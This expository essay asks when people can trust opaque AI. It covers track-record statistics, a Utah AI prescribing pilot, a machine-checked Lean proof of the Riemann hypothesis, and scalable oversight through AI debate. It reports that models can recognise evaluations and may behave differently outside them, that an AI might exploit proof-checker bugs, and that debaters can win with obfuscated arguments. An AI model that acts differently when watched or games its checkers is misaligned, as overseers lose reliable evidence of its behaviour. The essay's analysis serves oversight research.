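People who demand explanations from AI often accept much less from one another. A loan officer may turn an applicant down mainly because of a bad first impression, then cite a respectable reason that had little to do with the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that the human brain is largely a black box too, and that people are often wrong about their own motives. The reasons people give can justify a decision, but they do not describe the mental process behind it.

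Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations of automated decisions. They think these explanations should resemble the ones people give and usually don't need to describe the system's internal workings. An insurer's model, for example, could report that a driver's age and number of night trips raised the predicted risk of an accident. Research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues offers one reason people ask for more. According to Young (2022), the researchers think people wrongly believe they understand how other humans make decisions.

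Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for AI than for people. They start from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to an automatic control system, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. An everyday explanation would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high. This is accurate, but it omits what engineers needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can redesign a control system more easily than anyone can rewire a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people bear more responsibility for how algorithms behave and should examine them more closely. They accept that other considerations can override this default, for example if following it would mean losing a medical breakthrough.

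Their other argument is that some networks have no everyday reasons to report. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one for each pixel, that detects dogs partly by means of a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. Another program could offer an approximate translation, but nobody could verify that the translation was faithful. On this point, Günther and Kasirzadeh agree with Durán and Jongsma, although they draw the opposite lesson. They want people to study the design, while Durán and Jongsma want people to look for evidence of reliability.

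For anyone relying on a track record, how a system fails matters more than whether it is more opaque than a person. People have long experience of one another's mistakes, so hospital staff know that a tired radiologist may miss small things, and that one who reads adult scans well will probably read a sixteen-year-old's well too. A network with the same record might fail on a scan that any radiologist would find easy, so staff can predict less from its record than from the radiologist's. This is a reason to side with Hill, who argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that demanding more transparency from AI would not be a mistake even if AI were already as transparent as people.

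Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks specialists are a better comparison for AI than ordinary people are. Ross builds on Hardwig's account of dependence on experts, and argues that such dependence is reasonable because institutions license doctors and can revoke their licences, and because independently trained experts tend to reach the same conclusions. Ross argues that people mostly want transparency as a sign of trustworthiness, so other signs could replace it.

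Ross proposes three questions. Could the decision seriously affect anyone's welfare? If so, could a transparent method do the job equally well? If no such method exists, do the benefits of success exceed both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone? The last comparison is odd, because serious harm from leaving the task undone would normally be a reason to use the system.

The comparison with specialists also depends on institutions that AI largely lacks. Medical licensing has a long track record, and Ross concedes that no method of certifying opaque AI has a comparable one. Ross tentatively suggests measuring an AI system's experience in epochs (complete passes through its training data) instead of years, but further passes through the same data provide no evidence about how the system will perform on new cases. Ross's better suggestion is that developers could build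 several opaque models with different designs and different training data, and see whether they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more errors they share.

### What a clean record can prove

The limit on what a record without failures can show can be calculated precisely. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, each case is independent of the others, and the cases are typical of those the system will face later. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 3% and 100 cases, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. So a system that gets through 100 cases without failing either has a failure rate below about 3% or got a result that had less than a one-in-twenty chance of happening.

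The general rule comes from finding the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system has handled n cases without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. A system that fails 1% of the time would have about a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 cases without a failure.

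A pilot scheme in Utah illustrates the rule. On 5 October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health began prescribing acne medicines there without a doctor writing the prescription. The app analyses photos of the patient's face and their medical history, and can choose among eight topical medicines. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that physicians would review its work in three stages. The table follows the stages in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) and adds the limit that a clean record would support.

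| Patients | What the physician does | Upper limit on the failure rate if the record is clean |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Reviews each prescription before it goes out | About 3% |
| Next 400 | Reviews prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them | About 0.6%, counting all 500 patients |
| All later patients | Checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month | Falls further only as the physician checks more |

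KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the middle stage at about 500 patients, which would lower the second limit to 0.5%. A single failure would raise the limits to about 4.7% after 100 patients and just under 1% after 500.

The limit falls more slowly after the 500th patient. To bring it down to 0.1%, physicians would need 3,000 clean reviews in total, or 2,500 more. If they check one prescription in ten, the app will have issued about 25,000 more prescriptions by then. The company also says it tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If the app had made no mistakes on them and they were typical of real patients, the limit would already be 0.03%.

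Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm a failure could do. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, so some patients might otherwise go untreated. This looks like a reasonable case for trying an opaque system when judged by Ross's questions, provided that no transparent system would do as well at a similar price. The same record would be far too weak for dose-AI, because one wrong dose could kill.

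A system can be right almost every time and still be too dangerous to use, because some failures would be so bad that people could accept them at most once in a million cases. Showing that a system meets this standard would take about three million cases without such a failure, or 300 years at 10,000 cases a year. Durán credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with naming the underlying problem, "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

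Engineers who understand how a system works can sometimes show that it fails less than once in a million uses with far fewer trials than a track record alone would require. Suppose a disaster can happen only if two safeguards fail together, and each fails less than once in a thousand uses. About 3,000 clean trials of each safeguard would support those two rates, and multiplying them gives one in a million. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. To establish that, engineers need to know how the parts work and what could disable both at once, such as a shared sensor.

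### Where a record misleads

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot admits only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes, among others, people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes the app will eventually treat patients from the age of 13. Suppose teenagers made up a fifth of its patients. A clean record with 500 adults would still imply a failure rate of at most 0.6% among adults, but it would provide no such limit for teenagers. If the app failed with every teenager, the overall failure rate could be as high as 20.5%.

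Nobody expects the app to fail that often on teenagers, because teenage skin has much in common with adult skin. That is a good reason, but it comes from dermatology, not the app's record. It also rests on the assumption that the app responds to the features that teenage and adult skin share. With an opaque system, people would have to test that assumption on teenagers.

A track record also depends on the people who check the answers. Nolla must report how often the app's decisions agree with those of the reviewing physicians, but agreement does not prove that either is right. If the physicians notice only half of the app's failures, a clean record with 500 patients limits the true failure rate to about 1.2% instead of 0.6%. If a certain rash looks exactly like acne in photos, the physicians may miss every case of it, and more reviews would not reveal the problem. Patients' weekly check-ins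 could reveal it if the rash keeps getting worse, and so could the reports of harmful reactions that the company must send to the state within 24 hours. Both cover harms that patients can feel or see, so they are more useful for acne than for a disease that develops without symptoms over ten years.

The comparison with aspirin fails when a company changes its software. A tablet made today contains the same active molecule as one made in 1899, so a century of experience still applies. The old model's record does not apply to an updated model, so strictly speaking the count of clean cases should restart at zero. If a company updated its model after every 500 patients, it could never use the 3/n rule to show a failure rate below 0.6%, however many patients the company treated in total. Developers can quickly test the new version on stored cases, which catches many faults. But if they keep adjusting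 the model until it passes those cases, the cases are no longer representative of new ones.

More capable AI systems can undermine a track record in a way that drugs and simple classifiers cannot, because some language models can recognise that they are probably being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that one recent model usually considered whether it was being tested during an evaluation of its behaviour. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use will not necessarily behave worse outside tests, but its good behaviour in them may not carry over. If it doesn't, even three million clean tests would set no limit on how often the model fails in ordinary use. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or collect records from actual use, but the second approach requires people to accept the risk while the record builds up, as Utah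 has done with acne creams.

### Why a confident answer is weak evidence

When users have no track record for a system, they may go by how sure it sounds. This works to some extent with a careful specialist, who will admit to not knowing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures whether models do the same. In its AA-Omniscience test, models can decline to answer factual questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it did not answer correctly.

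Rates for leading models differed greatly in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

How often a model's answers are right depends on both these rates and how much the model knows. The next table shows the chance that an answer is right when a model gives one, in two hypothetical cases. In the first, every model answers half of the questions correctly, and in the second, nine in ten.

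| Model | Rate of guessing | Chance that an answer is right if the model gets 50% of questions right | The same if it gets 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% | 99.6% |

On hard questions, an answer from a model that often guesses is weak evidence that the model is right. An answer would raise the chance that the model is right from 50% to only 63% with the 59% rate, but to 96% with the 4% rate. The two answers could be equally fluent and detailed, so a user can't tell which figure applies without knowing how often that version of the model guesses on questions of the same kind.

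## Proofs that a computer can check and no person has read

A good track record still leaves each new answer uncertain. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the answer directly, and then the track record of its source no longer matters. The best-known case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of computer code, but no conventional paper. The next day, the communities that maintain the code's language and its main library certified the proof as correct, although no person had read all of it.

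Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s with a real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros determine the error in a smooth estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x.

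Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem from 6 October to 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from the note, in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards a promising combination of ideas until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One decisive step was a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, which Claude suggested should have √X links for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge also admitted, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), that the proof uses methods outside his field that he did not fully understand, so even he could not vouch for it by having followed it.

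### What the checkers established

Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step of an argument. Lean's users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his own checks, which covered all 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

The checkers had to make sure that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement that resembles it. Mathlib already contained a formal version, which a contributor had added "just for fun" years earlier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the wider project to which it belongs. The formal version is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Because this version existed before the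 proof, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof. Two separate comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matched it, as unwire.hk reported.

A small error in a definition can make a valid proof establish the wrong statement. Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 when the sum does not converge. If someone had defined the zeta function by the sum above for every s, the function would have equaled 0 across a vast region of numbers, and a few lines would have been enough to "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis. Every step would have been valid, but the proof would have been about a different function from Riemann's.

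The checkers also looked for hidden assumptions. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a cheat could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- When mathematicians group objects that they regard as equivalent, equivalent objects give the same group.
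- If a collection is not empty, one can choose a member of it.

A later result shows why the list matters. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a broader family of functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, its code passed an independent check but uses three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems. The computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from these axioms, but people still have to compare them with the theorems as published.

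A small program called the kernel checks each step. Lean treats each statement as a type, and a proof of it as an object of that type. Suppose f turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a is a proof of A. The kernel then accepts f applied to a as a proof of B. If a were a proof of something else, the kernel would reject the step. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so Claude could have reached a step by insight, trial and error or luck.

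Kernels can contain bugs, too. In summer 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026). The checkers therefore ran the Riemann proof through kernels that other programmers had written independently. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. A third kernel, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps.

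Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports two further precautions from the communities' joint statement. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reported that dozens of people rebuilt the library and obtained the same proof file. Some repeat runs were unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but none of the completed ones had found an error.

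### What a person still has to trust

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but someone who accepts the result relies on a few other things as well:

- **The definition.** Mathlib's statement has to mean what Riemann meant. The mathematician James Maynard raised this point with The New York Times, in a passage that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Specialists can read the definition, and Mathlib's contributors have proved that their zeta function equals the familiar sum wherever it should.
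- **The axioms.** If Lean's basic rules contradicted one another, Lean could prove anything. Mathematicians have good reason to think that they don't, but the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.
- **The kernels and the machines.** The checking programs must not all share an error, and the computers must have run them properly.
- **The people who report the checks.** Most of the public will never run Lean. Anyone with the skill and a suitable computer can, so a false report would not last long.

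Independently written kernels greatly reduce the risk from bugs, but they can still fail together, for example if all the programmers misread the same rule of Lean's logic. Adding another kernel with the same misreading would not help.

AI also makes rare kernel bugs more important. A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to be one that the kernel fails to catch, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find such an error. In a discussion among the Lean community (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain scheme for verified proofs, others immediately thought of many ways to cheat it. The inert copy and the separate kernels protect against deliberate cheating as well as accidents.

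Neither Alpöge's honesty nor Claude's reliability is on the list. People who accept the theorem defer to the checkers and need not defer to the AI system that found the proof. The doctor with the puzzling scan can't do the same, because no kernel can check the software's flag and confirm the cancer.

### The four-colour theorem and "Simon says"

Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can read. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one. A computer then confirmed that none of them could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map can exist. The computer's part took more than a thousand hours, and no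 person could repeat it by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is convincing, a logician can formalize it, and a person can survey it from beginning to end. No person could survey the new proof, so belief in the theorem depended partly on running a computer and checking its output, which is something like an experiment.

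Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. After proving many theorems in the usual way, Simon begins to say that he has verified some proofs that are too long to write out. The others trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" had the same form, but differed in that people have independent grounds for trusting computers.

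If Alpöge had announced only that Claude was sure of the result, mathematicians would have been in the Martians' position. With Lean, they can ignore Claude's assurances. Lean also improves on what Appel and Haken could offer in 1976, when critics of their four-colour proof had to trust a program written for that one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed that weakness by checking the whole proof in Coq, a general-purpose system similar to Lean.

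A proof that people can read and check isn't always safer than one that only a computer has checked. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Reviewers found a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair it.

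In November 2026 mathematicians could compare Claude's proof with a human attempt. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that also aims to prove the hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Masullo wrote it without AI and that an earlier attempt of his had failed. He said the draft was not fit for submission. Specialists could read his argument but could not yet say that it worked, whereas they could say that Claude's worked without being able to read it.

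### Whether correctness is enough

For about a year and a half before the announcement, interviewers had been asking mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that an enormous, unreadable Lean file would not count as a proof for him. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University does mathematics to understand, so he would ask the AI system how it had solved the problem. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said he would call the proof a major achievement if several kernels agreed, even if nobody understood it at first, and that researchers could then study it piece by piece.

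They differ partly because a proof serves two purposes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a joint statement of values and recommendations, says that proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. The number theorist Ken Ono said in the same interviews that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. A certificate from Lean is enough to remove that assumption, but anyone who wants to use the new method on another problem needs to know how it works.

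William Thurston valued the second job more. In a 1994 essay quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians should measure success by whether their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University applied a similar standard to Alpöge's proof. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians ask "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

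Brian Conrad of Stanford University told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. His complaint is partly fair, because the discoverer of a proof normally explains it, and Alpöge left much of that work to others. But they could not have started that work if Alpöge had held the proof back.

The mathematician Terence Tao says that people who spend months on a problem learn which approaches fail and which steps matter, and that their papers reflect this even when they don't spell it out. He calls this knowledge a "penumbra" and says that a machine-made proof can be correct without it. He divides mathematical work into producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but cannot complete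 the other three by themselves.

How much this matters depends on why people cannot follow the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished proofs that are badly explained from proofs so complex that nobody could read them in a lifetime. He thought a proof of the second kind would make mathematicians more certain of something they already believed but change little else. A badly explained proof, he expected, would start a race to understand it, and AI could help.

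### How understanding began to catch up

The evidence since November suggests that the problem is bad explanation. Early reports said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge said on 23 November that this figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A proof's line count is also a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. In September 2026, Claude needed 13 million lines of Lean to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, even though specialists had understood that proof for three decades.

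Volunteers first tried to shorten the Riemann proof by deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version would not compile. They found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the mathematical tools behind it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the team expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old boundaries between files, and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, but an ordinary 12-core computer can compile the compact version in an hour or two.

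Formal checking makes this kind of simplification much safer, because people who shorten a conventional proof may break it without noticing. Here the kernels could test every new version, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own computer checks of the compact version on 26 November. But no mathematician had read that version through when Sernau released it, and Claude had written all of its code and documentation.

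Rubinstein has also been explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI systems. The second version of his guide, dated 22 November, ran to 265 pages, and one central step still relied on 13 hypotheses that the guide did not prove. He has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its main ideas is to construct objects that are divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large themselves. A nonzero whole number is at least as large as any number that divides it, so these two requirements conflict, and the proof gets the bounds it needs from this conflict. Others have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also with a great deal of AI help, but nobody has fully reviewed them.

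MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page note that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted on 2 December. Holtz considers a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She proves that if the total of these samples stays within a certain bound on its growth, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the critical line would push the total past that bound. A reader can now follow why the bound would settle the question, but still has to go to the Lean code for the hardest part, the proof that the bound holds.

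In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that no zeros lie to the right of some fixed boundary less than 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) gives the boundary as 7/8, so zeros could still lie within a strip, whereas the full hypothesis allows them only on a line. OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long, and Radziwiłł called the company's papers on the subject horribly written. Within weeks, he said he could put the argument in half a page.

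Some proofs may not shrink like this. Tao pointed out in the earlier interviews that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof after half a century. The new explanations also need checking, because Lean certifies the code but not the English around it. An AI-written guide could misdescribe a correct proof, and only a reader who compared the two would notice.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has been more cautious than the Lean community. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute had moved the problem from "unsolved" to "active" by early December. The institute's rules normally require publication in a recognised journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Those rules make sense for a prize that rewards a contribution to mathematics, but nobody needs to wait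 two years to believe the theorem.

### Why few other questions allow this

The procedure depended on mathematicians agreeing beforehand on one short statement of exactly what a correct answer would establish. A machine could then do the rest. Most questions on which people might defer to AI have no such statement.

For the patient with a blood clot and a history of bleeding, Lean could easily verify that a full dose is the better choice if the four risks are as given and harm from the clot counts three times as much as harm from a bleed. But the risks and the weighting would enter the proof as assumptions, like Axiom Math's three extra axioms, so the proof would settle only the arithmetic, which nobody disputed.

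Political and moral questions are even harder to state formally. To prove that one national energy plan is better than another, someone would first have to define "better", including how to weigh cheap power now against damage in fifty years. People who disagree about the plans would disagree about the definition for the same reasons, so a proof based on one side's definition would give the other side no reason to change its mind.

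Software falls in between. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A hospital could ask for a proof that its prescribing program never prescribes a drug listed among a patient's allergies. The proof would be worth having because it would hold for every patient, whereas a clean record with 500 patients would not rule out an error with the next one. But it would not protect a patient whose allergy nobody had written down.

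## How a weaker judge can assess a stronger system

When nobody can state a question formally enough for Lean to check the answer, the judge has to be a person or a less capable AI system that people already trust. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of judging such answers well. Their main hope is that judging an answer is easier than producing it. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023), illustrates this principle with examples from sport, shopping and software.

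The principle holds for a software bug that someone has already pointed out. A person reading a large program will probably miss some of its bugs, but if an AI critic names the faulty line and supplies an input that triggers the fault, the person can run the program and see it fail. Signatures are an exception, because people can sign their own names in a second but find it much harder to tell whether a signature is genuine. Leike also doubted that societies have a good way of telling which economic policies work, and choosing between two national energy plans raises the same difficulty.

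Even in software, where a failed run proves that a program has a bug, a critic's failure to find one doesn't prove that there are none. Critics are still useful. In an experiment that Leike described, people found more flaws in summaries when they could also read a model's criticisms. Leike proposed measuring this help by planting a known flaw in a real answer and comparing how often people find it with and without a critic. The planted flaws have to resemble natural ones, or the test will make the critic look better than it is.

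### Two systems argue and a judge decides

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the critic a reason to try hard. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, answers Alaska while the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should have won, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

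A debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never hears most of the considerations for and against each place and needs to assess only the point where the argument ends. That point is evidence about the whole question only if both sides chose their strongest lines and if, in Irving and colleagues' words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

They used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, to work out how far this could extend a judge's reach. Let H be a judge with limited computing time and q a yes-or-no question. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice can win honestly if

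∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means that Alice has some argument x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob gives. Each extra turn adds another "for some" or "for every" and lets the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a judge with limited computing time who reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly.

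Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. She must then split that total into the primes below 500,000 and the primes above it. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob picks a half she got wrong, and she has to split it again. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up at each split and test whether that last number is prime.

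*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation of about a million steps, each combining two binary digits into one, and Bob names one step that is wrong. The judge can decide the debate by reading 23 binary digits: 20 to identify the step Bob means, and three to compare Alice's result for that step with its two inputs.

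Debate works as a check if the debaters are perfect and the judge gets the last step right, but in practice debaters have limited abilities and judges make mistakes.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debater may be able to tell that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob runs a quick standard test and learns that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. To find out which, he would have to find a factor, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time. Bob therefore has to guess which range to dispute, and Alice will probably win. The judge could run the same quick test here, but most questions have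 no such shortcut.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls these obfuscated arguments and notes that they arose unplanned in earlier experiments. In its solution, Alice, now called the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities to pursue and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right, and gains more the larger Bob's error is.

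For simplicity, suppose that exactly one of the ten claims in the prime-number example is false. Bob can say so and give each claim the same 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is still zero, so Alice's argument fails. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and so cannot exploit the 90% figures. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, which means Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice makes the next round just as tangled, the error shrinks to about one point.

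An honest Bob can provably win on average against a false argument without needing much more computing power than Alice. But the proven bound on Bob's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per round, so Alice must split questions into only a few parts at a time. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the individual claims change slightly. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority result holds even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. An argument that fails if any one of its many parts is wrong is much less stable. The protocol rejects a true answer if only unstable arguments support it.

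The reward for honesty may also be very small. The number ρ measures stability and is 4 in the drug example. With five rounds of splitting, an honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff would be 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. A reward that small could be hard to learn from in training. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was also wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

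### How people and AI systems perform as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions where people often start with the wrong idea. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned US policy in the 1970s on supersonic aircraft, which some people believe never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. The researchers recorded 507 human judgments across five experiments.

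Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, so debate corrected some misconceptions but left them less than eight percentage points above chance. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that used weighted voting improved more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

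Style can also sway people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tricks such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies moved 369 judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

To limit the effect of persuasion, a person can ignore how convincing an AI system's answer sounds and accept it only if it passes certain checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol of this kind, in which each check has a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. People would still have to find such checks for the question at hand and make sure that they fail independently.

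Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated what determines whether debate helps. A strong model solved programming problems or grid puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Sometimes the judge saw only the solver's defence of its answer, and sometimes it also saw the views of a critic, which was free to agree with the solver. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

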